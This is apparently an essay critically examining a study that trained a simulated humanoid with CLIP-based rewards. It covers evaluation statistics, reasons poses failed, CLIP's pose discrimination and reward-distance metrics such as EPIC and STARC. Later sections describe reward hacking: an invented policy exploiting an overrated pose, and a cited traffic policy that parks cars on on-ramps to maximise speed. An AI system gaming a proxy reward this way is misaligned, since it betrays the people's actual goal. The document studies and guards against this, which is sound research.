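"Standing up" is the least impressive of the five successes because the robot starts on its feet and half an episode lasts only 0.75 seconds. An object dropped from 1.4 metres, the starting height of the torso, takes 0.53 seconds to fall, and a toppling body takes longer. A policy that merely delayed its fall might therefore come close to passing. Scoring an untrained robot would show how close, but Rocamonde and colleagues report no such test. For kneeling, the failed runs with smaller encoders provide a similar check, since they show that a robot doesn't end up on its knees by accident.

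### One policy out of four runs

With 100 successes in 100 episodes, the 95% Wilson interval (a margin of error for proportions that still works near 0% and 100%) runs from 96% to 100%. For hands on hips it runs from 54% to 73%, and for the two zeros from 0% to 4%. These intervals are fairly tight, but they describe only the one policy that the rater watched and don't show how often training produces such a policy. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human demonstrations and corrections, gives the same warning about its tests on physical robots, where each policy came from a single training run and the error bars therefore cover only variation between test episodes.

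The 100 episodes also vary little. All of them start from nearly the same upright position and last 1.5 seconds, so a policy that succeeds once will usually succeed again. This may be why seven of the eight results are exactly 0% or 100%.

Training runs can differ much more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting the spread between seeds as well as the average.

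If only one run in four learns a given pose, the chance that at least one of four runs learns it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If a successful run is then selected by its CLIP reward, the table shows 100%, just as it would if all four runs had worked. The chance of getting all five successes this way is about 15%, which makes such a low rate less plausible. If one run in two succeeds, the chance is 72%. So training probably works reasonably often for these poses, but it is hard to be more precise without results for each seed.

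Picking the best of several scores also tends to exaggerate the winner's score, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns in a study of agents that play Atari games. That problem is milder here because Rocamonde and colleagues chose the policy by its CLIP reward and had a person score it separately, so a lucky human rating could not affect the choice. The selection also needs no human labels, so anyone using the method could do the same with four training runs. The 100% is a fair estimate for a policy chosen this way from four runs, but it is probably too optimistic for a single run.

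Choosing the copy with the highest CLIP reward could have hurt the results for the failed poses. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, a copy that crosses its arms better may have been among the 311 that the rater never saw. The robot could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg, but an episode with a quarter of its steps correct still counts as a failure, so a pose can score 0% even if the robot sometimes held it.

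### What counts as half

In their main text, Rocamonde and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot does the pose in "at least 50%" of the steps, but in the appendix they say they counted values "above 50 steps". The rater sorted episodes into five buckets, so this difference decides whether the episodes in the middle bucket count as successes. It would hardly matter if the rater had recorded an exact number of steps.

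If the rater rounded to the nearest bucket, the middle bucket covers episodes with roughly 38 to 62 good steps. A robot could pass under the first rule by holding the pose for about 0.6 seconds, but it would need more than 0.9 seconds under the second.

How the middle bucket is counted is most likely to matter for hands on hips, the only pose with mixed results. When 100 similar episodes split 64 to 36, many of them may lie close to the pass mark, where the middle bucket is. If that bucket held 20 episodes and the reported 64% includes them, the stricter rule would lower the result to 44%. If the 64% leaves them out, the looser rule would raise it to 84%, and calling the pose a failure would start to seem harsh. The five perfect scores could also drop under the stricter rule, but only if some of their episodes were in the middle bucket.

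Some allowance is reasonable, since a robot that starts upright needs time to get down into a kneel or the splits. The short episodes are harder to defend. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that aggressively cutting episodes short can skew results a good deal. A robot that kneels for 0.8 seconds and then topples over passes the test, even though it would have spent only about 5% of the episode kneeling under the environment's usual limit of 1,000 steps.

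### Who did the rating

The rater was Victoriano Montesinos, one of the paper's five authors, who had also implemented and run many of the experiments. Rocamonde and colleagues call the protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they add on their project page that numbers based on human labels might be misleading. They posted videos of the trained robots there so that readers could judge for themselves.

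This can affect the numbers even when everyone is honest. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot poured the ice, paused for a few seconds while lowering the cup, then put it down and tipped it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that somebody else apply them, because an outsider is more likely to notice ambiguous wording. They also recommend that the evaluator see different policies in mixed order, without knowing which is which. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calls this the field's reference protocol.

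Montesinos knew which pose each robot was supposed to be doing. That could affect the rating when the hands are near the hips, because the rater has to decide whether a forearm without a separately moving hand ends at the "base of the hips" or slightly above it. It would make no difference for a clear kneel.

### A sounder protocol

The most useful change would have been for the rater to watch 25 episodes from each of the four seeds instead of 100 from the best one. This would have required no extra rating, and readers would know whether one run or all four had learned the pose. If all 25 episodes from a seed succeeded, the Wilson interval for that seed would still start at 87%.

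Rocamonde and colleagues say they did not study goal-baseline regularization more thoroughly because of the work human evaluation requires. For the main results, that work looks manageable. The 800 rated episodes come to 20 minutes of footage, and 100 episodes from every seed would come to 80 minutes. Sorting clips takes longer than playing them, but a few raters could sort the larger set in a few days at most.

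*Mulligan* comes close to a stricter evaluation. In simulation, the researchers trained five seeds per method and tested each final policy after a preset number of training steps, so they could not pick a good moment afterwards. On physical robots, the operator ran the competing policies from the same starting positions under anonymous labels that changed for each position. A similar test for the humanoid could have several outside raters score clips from all four seeds, mixed in random order with clips of untrained robots.

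These raters would still know what they were looking for. A harder test is to show people a clip and ask what the robot is doing. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, using videos of a robot arm whose movements they had designed to express states such as curiosity or fear. For every movement, viewers chose the intended state more often than any other, and significantly more often than chance.

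Beating chance doesn't take many correct answers, though. With the eight humanoid poses as options, a guesser is right one time in eight, so six correct answers from 20 people would already be statistically significant. The recognition rates themselves are more informative. *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports rates from 40% to 95% across emotions that the small humanoid NAO acted out.

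Wrong answers can be useful too. In *Using the Pepper Robot to Support Sign Language Communication* (2025), all 12 participants read the humanoid robot's sign for "perfume" as the similar sign for "good". If most viewers of the hands-on-hips clips answered "standing up", that would show that the pose had failed and what it looked like instead.

Viewers may fail to name a pose that the robot performed correctly because they don't know the term for it. A participant in *EMOTION* (2024), a study of humanoid gestures, was unfamiliar with "jazz hands" and would not have recognised the gesture without seeing the prompt. "Lotus position" could also be unfamiliar, so it would be sensible to accept "meditating" or "sitting cross-legged" as well.

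A single yes or no also hides how close a robot came. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a policy for flipping and serving pancakes that succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but in 18 attempts it failed to pick the pancake up afterwards. For crossed arms, a rater could record separately whether the robot stayed upright, brought both forearms in front of its chest and crossed them. These records would show whether the reported 0% came from a robot that almost crossed its arms or one that just stood there.

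Raters can also score how natural a movement looks. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), raters judged success and human-likeness separately, and sometimes called a movement human-like even though the robot had failed the task.

Poses can also be checked without a rater, because the simulator tracks where every body part is and what it touches. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time, and note that it works especially well in simulation, where the full state is known. A formula for kneeling might require both shins to touch the floor and the torso to stay above a certain height from step 40 onwards. Such a formula is a lot like the hand-written rewards that CLIP replaced, but it can be much cruder because policies aren't trained on it and so can't learn to exploit its gaps.

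## Finding out why a pose fails

Crossed arms and standing on one leg failed in every episode, and hands on hips failed in 36 of 100. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture a reason for each failure but did not test the reasons separately. The cause matters because a better encoder won't help a robot that physically can't balance, and a better body won't help if CLIP gives the wrong pose the highest score.

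### The three poses

A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, because only the arms differ. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that the CLIP models of the time could not pick up such subtle differences. If so, a humanoid that just stands already earns close to the highest reward available, and the policy would gain little by moving its arms.

Like the prompt for crossed arms, the prompt for raised arms starts with "a humanoid robot standing up" and describes a pose that differs from plain standing only in the arms. The raised-arms pose succeeded in every episode, so the encoder can respond to arm position at least sometimes. Raised arms change the outline of the body, while crossed arms mostly stay inside it, which may be why only raised arms worked.

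Rocamonde and colleagues give the same explanation for hands on hips, but it doesn't fit as well. If every way of standing had earned the same CLIP score, the robot would have had no reason to put its hands on its hips, yet it did so in 64 episodes. Unless its arms settled there by accident, the encoder must have scored the pose at least slightly higher than others. If the robot's usual mistake was to put its hands on its chest, perhaps the encoder detected the bent elbows but not where the hands ended up. The body can hold the pose, and a simulated humanoid later learned it using a reward from a diffusion model (a network that generates images).

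The humanoid's body may be why it fails to stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues think its round feet may make the pose very hard to learn or even impossible. A person on one leg balances partly by using the ankle to shift pressure around under the sole. The simulated robot has no ankle joints, and its foot touches the floor at almost a single point, so it can only correct a lean by moving the rest of its body.

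"Impossible" still seems too strong, given how short the test is. Suppose the robot is a weight on top of a stiff one-metre stick that pivots freely at the floor. If it starts at a small angle θ₀ from vertical, its lean after t seconds is roughly

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/l)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the stick. Starting from 2 degrees, it leans by about 11 degrees after 0.75 seconds, which is half an episode. A robot that lifted one foot neatly could therefore come close to passing without balancing at all. It would first have to shift its weight over the other foot and stop it there, which is probably the hard part.

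### What the researchers tried

Rocamonde and colleagues reworded the prompts and changed the training settings, but this gained little. They also tried goal-baseline regularization on the three poses at strengths (α) of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The results at 0.2 looked about the same as without regularization, and the results at the higher values were worse. The researchers suggest that regularization may mainly help smaller encoders, or that it improves the reward too little to make a visible difference in the trained robot.

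The baseline prompt could be another reason. It was "a humanoid robot" for every pose, while the goal prompt for crossed arms was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed". The direction from the baseline to the goal includes standing up as well as crossing the arms, so a robot that stands with its arms at its sides still gets credit for standing. Using "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline would isolate the arms better. Rocamonde and colleagues report no runs with that baseline, so regularization might still help with poses that are variations on standing.

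The failed attempts also reveal little about the cause. New prompts and a different α change the reward, so they can't help if the robot is unable to balance. Other training settings can't help if the reward is highest for the wrong pose.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder scores the right pose no higher than a rival pose | The trained robot's CLIP score equals or beats that of a correct pose | Set the body in the pose by hand, render it and compare scores, with no training |
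| The body cannot hold the pose | The robot falls or drifts out of the pose even when it starts there | Train on a hand-written reward for the same pose, with episodes that start in it |
| The policy never finds the pose | A correct pose scores clearly higher than anything the robot did in training | Start some episodes in the pose and train with the CLIP reward again |
| The camera or the body's shape hides the pose | A person can't recognise the pose in a still frame either | Score the same body from other angles, closer up or with arms of another colour |

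Scoring frames posed by hand is the best place to start because it takes minutes and needs no training. MuJoCo lets a programmer set the joint angles directly and render the result without running the physics, so this works even for a pose in which the robot would fall over. Because irrelevant details also affect the score, each pose should be rendered in a few dozen variations, which would show whether scores differ more between poses than within them. The comparison poses should include plain standing and near misses, such as hands that touch without crossing, hands on the chest, and a foot that hasn't quite left the floor.

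Rocamonde and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with human labels for individual frames, but they report the results only for kneeling. They took the frames from training runs, which would contain few correct examples of crossed arms. Posing the body by hand avoids this problem.

The next step is to compare the scores of the hand-posed robot with those of the trained robot. If the trained robot already scores as high as a correct pose, the training algorithm has worked and the problem is the reward, so more training would not help. If the correct pose scores clearly higher, the encoder is probably good enough, and the problem is in the robot's body or the training algorithm.

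A hand-written reward can separate these two. Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2022), in *PoseScript*, a dataset of human poses with written descriptions, provide suitable rules for reading a pose from joint positions. Let x_L and x_R be the sideways positions of the left and right hands, measured in metres towards the body's left. Normally x_L is larger. The rule treats the hands as crossed if

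x_L − x_R ≤ −0.15,

so the left hand must be at least 15 centimetres to the right of the right hand. They also shift each threshold randomly by up to 5 centimetres, because people disagree about borderline cases. The margin excludes hands that only touch, as the human rater did for the robot.

A training reward for crossed arms could combine this difference with the height of the torso and a requirement that both hands be in front of the torso. Without that requirement, the robot could cross its arms above its head or behind its back. If the robot learns the pose from this reward with the same training algorithm and settings, its body can make the pose and the algorithm can find it, so the failure must come from CLIP's score or the picture.

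A pose may fail because it is impossible for the robot or just hard to reach. Starting episodes in the pose helps distinguish the two. If the robot starts on one leg and learns to stay there for a second, its body can hold the pose, and the original difficulty was getting into it. If it always falls, its round feet are a more likely cause, although a failed training run can't prove that no policy would work. Repeating the run with flat feet and ankle joints would be more convincing.

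Each arm has two motors at the shoulder and one at the elbow, so the robot can't twist its upper arm independently as a person can. This might rule out some of the usual ways of folding the arms. Posing the body by hand would quickly show whether it does.

A pose may also fail because the robot is too small in the image. ViT-bigG-14, the encoder used to train kneeling successfully, divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 16 by 16 grid at an input size of 224 pixels. If the robot fills half the height of the frame, a forearm is only slightly longer than one square. Moving the camera closer would make the arms cover more squares, and might be enough to fix crossed arms without a new encoder. The rater could apparently tell touching hands from crossed ones, so a person can probably see the pose, at least in video.

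### What the brief successes rule out

The team said when announcing the work that the robot could briefly cross its arms and stand on one leg, though not competently. For crossed arms, this counts against the explanations that the body cannot get into the pose and that the policy never came across it. Holding the pose should not be hard, since the same robot learned to stand and to keep its arms raised. The most likely remaining explanation is that CLIP's score did not rise enough when the arms crossed, because of either the encoder or the view.

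The evidence is weaker for standing on one leg. Lifting a foot for a moment shows that the policy can reach the pose but not that the body can hold it, so the round feet remain a plausible explanation. CLIP could also be the cause. If it scores standing on one leg no higher than standing on two, training will not favor the pose that is more likely to end in a fall.

Plotting the CLIP score for each frame of the videos of these moments would be even easier than posing the body by hand. The plot would show whether the score rises as the arms cross or the foot leaves the floor. A flat line would suggest a problem with the encoder or the picture, while a clear peak would mean that the reward was right and the training failed to exploit it.

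### How well CLIP tells poses apart

Direct measurements of CLIP support the conjecture about subtle poses. Delmas and colleagues ran the test closest to the humanoid case, since they also used rendered bodies. They gave CLIP written descriptions and measured how often the matching pose was among its top 1, 5 or 10 choices. CLIP averaged 1.6% across the three cutoffs, compared with 45.3% for their own model, trained on pairs of poses and descriptions. Random guessing among the 1,234 test poses would average about 0.4%.

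Their descriptions are much harder than the humanoid prompts, averaging about 50 words and covering details such as which knee is higher. Some were too long for CLIP to read in full, but its score stayed below 2% even on the ones that fit. CLIP worked well on simple descriptions such as "person sitting" and on one about raised arms. Similarly, the humanoid succeeded at raising its arms but failed at crossing them. *PoseEmbroider* (2024), a later project on representing human poses, similarly describes CLIP-like models as fairly good at standard poses such as standing or sitting but not precise enough for detailed or uncommon ones.

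In *Exploring the Use of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training for Human Posture Classification*, Dobrzycki, Bernardos and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine CLIP encoders could sort real photographs into six yoga poses. Random guessing would get 16.7% right.

| Encoder | Correct |
|---|---|
| RN50x16 (the best of the nine) | 49.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 35.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images | 28.3% |
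| ViT-B/32 | 24.5% |
| RN50 (the smallest in the kneeling comparison) | 20.8% |

Accuracy did not rise steadily with encoder size. But all nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 53, so the test probably used only 53 pictures, which gives each figure a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. The test also didn't include an encoder as large as ViT-bigG-14.

The prompts used Sanskrit names such as "Dhanurasana", which Dobrzycki and colleagues think are rare in CLIP's training data. The low scores may reflect unfamiliar vocabulary as much as posture. After further training on a little over 400 labelled pictures, the small ViT-B/32 encoder got 99.1% right. Replacing the names with numbers in that training made no real difference (98.2% against 96.3%). The pictures contain enough information to tell these poses apart, and even a small encoder can learn to use it.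 However, yoga poses differ from each other much more than crossed arms differ from standing.

An encoder can also retain a pose in its internal features without matching it to the right words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, tested this on photographs of hands by training a probe, a simple linear formula that uses a frozen encoder's features to predict how far each finger was bent. With CLIP ViT-L, whose image encoder has about 300 million parameters, the probe explained 55% of the variation in the angles. The best probe, which used another encoder, was off by 6.1 degrees on average. The best result from asking a generative VLM for the angles in words was off by 20 degrees.

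The humanoid's reward is closer to the answer in words, because it depends on how well the picture matches a sentence. It also uses CLIP's final embedding, while Shkolnikov read the features from an earlier layer, where they held slightly more information about the angles. A probe could help show why crossed arms fail. The simulator can supply thousands of frames with known joint angles, so nobody has to label them by hand. If a probe can separate crossed arms from plain standing but the sentence match can't, the image encoder has kept the information and the problem is in matching it to the words. A picture of the correct pose might then work better than a sentence as the goal, as it did in the 2022 robot-arm experiments.

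More precise wording is a less promising fix. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Chandy Jacob (2025) used CLIP-type encoders to sort photographs of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. With plain labels, CLIP's ViT-B/32 got 71.2% right. Descriptions of the body, such as "hips and knees bent at right angles" for sitting, lowered this to 62.8%, and short descriptions of the action lowered it further, to 52.6%. Spelling out where each forearm goes could easily make a humanoid prompt work worse too, which fits with the fact that rewording those prompts has not helped.

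### Whether newer encoders have closed the gap

The tests published so far don't show that newer encoders do better than the original CLIP. Tang and Chandy Jacob compared it with two of them. MetaCLIP 2, trained on more carefully selected data, got 68.8% right with plain labels, but with only 285 photographs, its difference from CLIP is too small to mean much. SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, got 36.5%, barely better than guessing. They attribute SigLIP's result to a loss that produces flatter scores, but that alone wouldn't change which label scores highest, so something else must have gone wrong too.

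*Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images* (2025) reports 63.4% for the newer SigLIP 2 and 75.9% for a version of CLIP with extra training on the task. A classifier that used only CLIP's image-text similarities, the same quantity as the humanoid's reward, got 35.9%. This result is weak evidence about the similarities themselves, because the classifier had probably failed to train. Its average recall was exactly one third in every run, as it would be if the classifier gave the same answer for every picture in a three-way test.

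Shkolnikov found almost no difference between encoder generations on hands. The probe explained 55.9% of the variation with SigLIP 2 and 55.1% with the original CLIP, both in the ViT-L size. Size made some difference, as the figure for SigLIP fell from 55.0% to 47.9% in the smaller ViT-B version. *PoseBench* (2026), which covers 31 models from 10 families, reports that awareness of pose doesn't rise steadily with model size. However, it tests the orientation of rigid objects, and an encoder could do well on that but still fail to detect a bent elbow.

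Generative VLMs, which answer questions about images in text, also have trouble with joints. In *HandVQA* (2026), models with extra training usually scored above 80% on questions about the distances between parts of the hand and their relative positions. On questions about joint angles, most scored below 70%, and the best reached 74.35%. *HandVQA* attributes this to the image encoder being frozen during the extra training, so the model could not learn to see finer detail.

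Researchers who need precise poses often supplement a general image encoder with a second one trained to estimate poses. *UniPose* (2024), a system for describing and editing human poses, estimated poses poorly with CLIP's image encoder alone and much better with a pose encoder added. *Pose-RFT* (2025) uses the same combination, on the grounds that CLIP learned from captions that describe a whole image only coarsely. However, an encoder trained on photographs of people might work poorly on the rendered humanoid, and its output would still have to be connected to the sentence describing the pose.

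None of these tests includes the humanoid's own failed poses or an encoder as large as ViT-bigG-14. A newer or larger model may well distinguish crossed arms from plain standing, and a few dozen hand-posed frames would be enough to test this.

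## Measuring a reward before training on it

Scoring frames of known poses, as suggested above for crossed arms, can also produce a single number for the quality of a reward. The usual way to evaluate a reward is to train a policy on it and judge the resulting behaviour. For the humanoid, each evaluation takes a full training run and a person to watch the videos, so comparing four encoders at several strengths α of goal-baseline regularization would take dozens of runs. With the scoring method, a person labels the frames once, and testing a new encoder or value of α only requires scoring them again.

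*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives two further reasons for testing a reward without training on it. Training can fail even when the reward is good, which makes the reward look bad. A flawed reward can also produce the right behaviour by luck. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A, and nobody notices the error until A is unavailable and the agent picks C, the worst option. The paper instead proposes the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which compares two reward functions directly.

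### From two rewards to one number

EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is called potential shaping. It might pay the robot for lowering its torso and charge it for rising again. Over a long episode the payments cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. To remove any such shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R with a canonical version:

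C(R) = R(s, a, s′) − M(s) + γ[M(s′) − M̄].

Here M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a randomly drawn action and next state, and M̄ is the average of M over randomly drawn states. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale and constant offsets, so it doesn't matter that CLIP's scores for different poses may all lie within a few hundredths of each other.

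For poses, the canonical version is very simple. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that both rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches. The averages M(s), M(s′) and M̄ are then all equal to the mean reward R̄, and

C(R) = R(s′) − R̄ + γ(R̄ − R̄) = R(s′) − R̄.

Subtracting a constant does not change the correlation, so it is enough to correlate CLIP's scores with the human labels. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages combine independently drawn states, and that a learned reward can be inaccurate on combinations unlike its training data. This problem does not arise for a reward computed from a single frame.

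The human label serves as the true reward: 1 if the frame shows the pose and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of goal frames, m₁ and m₀ the mean CLIP reward of goal and non-goal frames, and σ the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all frames. The mean of the product of reward and label is pm₁, because non-goal frames contribute nothing. The covariance is therefore

pm₁ − p[pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

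The labels have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ.

The correlation equals the gap between the two mean standardized rewards multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). This factor is never more than 0.5, so the correlation is at most half the gap. Rocamonde and colleagues leave the factor out in the caption to their histograms of standardized CLIP rewards, where they equate the correlation with the gap between the dotted lines marking the means.

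### What a given distance can mean

As an invented example, suppose half the frames are goals, goal frames have a mean reward of 0.28, non-goal frames have a mean of 0.26, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then ρ = 0.5 × 0.02/0.02 = 0.5, and D = 0.5. An uninformative reward would have D = 0.71.

If only one frame in ten is a goal, and the means and the standard deviation stay the same, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so ρ = 0.3 and D = 0.59. If the spread within each group stays fixed instead of the overall spread, D is 0.58. The reward looks worse, although CLIP separates the two groups just as well as before. Distances are therefore comparable only between rewards tested on the same frames, or at least on sets with a similar share of goals.

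Even a reward that ranks every goal frame above every non-goal frame usually has a distance above 0. With yes/no labels, ρ reaches 1 only if the reward takes two values. If the rewards are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value and the top half are the goals, D is 0.26. If only the top tenth are goals, D is 0.49, nearly the same as in the first example, where the groups probably overlap a lot. Some of this spread is useful because it rewards partial progress, but it still increases the EPIC distance from the labels.

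A sensible additional measure would be the chance that a random goal frame scores higher than a random non-goal frame. It doesn't depend on the share of frames that are goals, and it equals 100% whenever every goal frame scores higher than every non-goal frame.

### The kneeling frames

Rocamonde and colleagues built the labelled set from the training run with the highest CLIP reward under their largest encoder, ViT-bigG-14. They recorded episodes from every saved copy of that run's policy and pooled the images from all time steps. One author then labelled each image as kneeling or not, using the same criterion as for the videos.

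Using every saved copy was a good decision. Early copies presumably fall or flail and later ones kneel, so the pool should contain both failures and successes. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes the frames as coming from "a pre-trained expert policy", which would be a much narrower set. Gleave and colleagues also recommend broad coverage of plausible situations.

Rocamonde and colleagues don't report how many frames the set contains or what share show kneeling, so readers can't convert a distance into a gap between means. Neighbouring frames are 0.015 seconds apart and nearly identical, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of images. The kneeling criterion also excludes a robot that is losing its balance, which can be hard to see in a still image.

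The choice of run matters more, because a policy trained on a smaller encoder would drift towards poses that encoder overrates, and some of those poses may never occur in a run guided by ViT-bigG-14. The test would then miss the smaller encoder's worst mistakes. On the other hand, ViT-bigG-14's score presumably rose during this run as the robot learned to kneel, which could make that encoder's correlation look better than it would on other frames. Pooling frames from runs with all four encoders would have been fairer but would have required more labelling.

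*VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language* nevertheless describes the distance as "pretty predictive empirically". The published evidence is the comparison of four encoders on one pose, kneeling.

### Does the correlation decide how good the policy is?

When the true reward is a yes/no label, the correlation alone does not determine the quality of the best policy for the CLIP reward. Rocamonde and colleagues make a much stronger statement in their appendix, that this quality "depends entirely" on the correlation, but a small invented example shows that this is wrong.

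| Frames | Share of the set | Correct pose? | CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pose | 50% | Yes | 0.3 |
| Neutral pose | 49% | No | 0.2 |
| Odd pose | 1% | No | 0.9 |

The non-goal frames have a mean of 0.214 and the overall standard deviation is about 0.082, so ρ ≈ 0.5 × 0.086/0.082 ≈ 0.53. The distance is 0.49, slightly better than in the first example. But each step in the odd pose gives three times as much reward as a step in the goal pose, so if the robot can hold the odd pose, the best policy reaches it as fast as possible and stays there, which would make its success rate zero.

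If the labelled set contained no odd frames, the CLIP reward would take only two values on that set, one for each label. The correlation would be 1 and the distance 0, but the best policy would still steer the humanoid toward the odd pose.

The statement fails in the other direction too. If half the frames are non-goal frames that score 0.3, 49% are sloppy versions of the goal pose that score 0.2, and 1% are a perfect version that scores 0.9, then ρ is about −0.53 and D is 0.87, worse than for an uninformative reward. The best policy still holds the perfect pose, because correlation averages over frames while an optimal policy depends on the highest rewards it can sustain.

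Unlike an ideal optimizer, a real training algorithm may never find a rare pose. The correlation is therefore more useful in practice than these examples suggest, since a reward that separates common poses well will usually push the policy in the right direction. But a stronger algorithm could do worse with the same reward, because it could find the rare poses.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind to make their own method fail. In a simulated maze, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, then trained policies on it.

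| Reward used for training | D, random policy | D, expert | D, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the random policy's data, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences, and on the expert's data it looks perfect. Data from a mixture of the two policies revealed its flaw because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal. The kneeling frames, like this mixture, include varied behaviour, since they come from every stage of training, but they are from a single run and could still fail to reveal a flaw like Mirage's.

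### When a small distance does limit the loss

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance can guarantee a good policy. Let R be the true reward, and compare the policy that is best for R with the policy that is best for the substitute reward. The loss, measured as discounted true return, is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures coverage: at every time step, neither policy may visit any transition more than K times as often as the test set contains it. As D goes to 0 with K fixed, so does the loss. A pose that is missing from the test set but that the policy visits makes K infinite, and the guarantee disappears.

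In the odd-pose example, the policy ends up spending all its time in a pose that makes up 1% of the frames, so K is at least 100. With the humanoid's discount factor of 0.95, the bound on the loss is about 11,000, but no policy could lose more than 20 because the true reward is at most 1 per step. Even if K were only 2, the smallest possible value when half the frames are goals, D would have to be below 0.044 for the bound to fall below 20. All four encoders in the kneeling comparison had distances far above that.

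In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik, Gleave and colleagues (2023) criticise this bound for comparing the loss with the size of the reward instead of with the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. A loss that is small relative to the size of the reward can still be nearly all the return the agent could have gained. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

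Their own family of distances, STARC, takes the environment's dynamics into account. Write J(π) for the true return of policy π. If the substitute reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a positive constant. There is a matching lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small d is both necessary and sufficient for that loss to be small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

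Using STARC on the humanoid would be difficult. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and estimates of the distance in continuous environments are noisy. On Reacher, a simulated arm, an altered but equivalent copy of the true reward got a distance of 0.90 instead of 0, while the negated reward got 1.71. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Computing the distance would also require the true reward for a large sample of transitions, which for poses means many more human labels.

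The later paper *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a substitute reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions of some reference policy. In all five test environments, the correlation broke down when a policy was trained on the substitute alone. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as the self-driving cars drove like people. When a policy was trained to maximise speed, it parked cars on the on-ramps so that the highway stayed clear, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

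They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a related one. Let z be the new policy's average substitute reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Then the change in average true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

ρz − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − z²).

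The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is computed by dividing how often the new policy visits each state and action by how often the reference does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits and subtracting 1. It is 0 if nothing has changed.

In the odd-pose example, the labelled frames stand in for the reference policy's visits. A policy that always holds the odd pose has χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 and z ≈ 7.9. The theorem of Liu and colleagues then gives a bound of −1.00, and the version by Laidlaw and colleagues gives −1.08. The real change is also −1, since the share of correct frames drops from 0.5 to 0 and the labels' standard deviation is 0.5. The theorem of Liu and colleagues therefore correctly allows for this complete failure, which the correlation of 0.53 does not show.

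Both bounds guarantee an improvement only if z is greater than √((1 − ρ²)χ²). For a policy that visits only goal frames, in the same proportions as the labelled set, this condition reduces to ρ > 0.71, or D < 0.38, whatever the share of goals. A policy that settles into one high-scoring pose has usually moved much further from the reference, so it needs a higher correlation. If it reaches a pose that the reference never visits, neither theorem applies.

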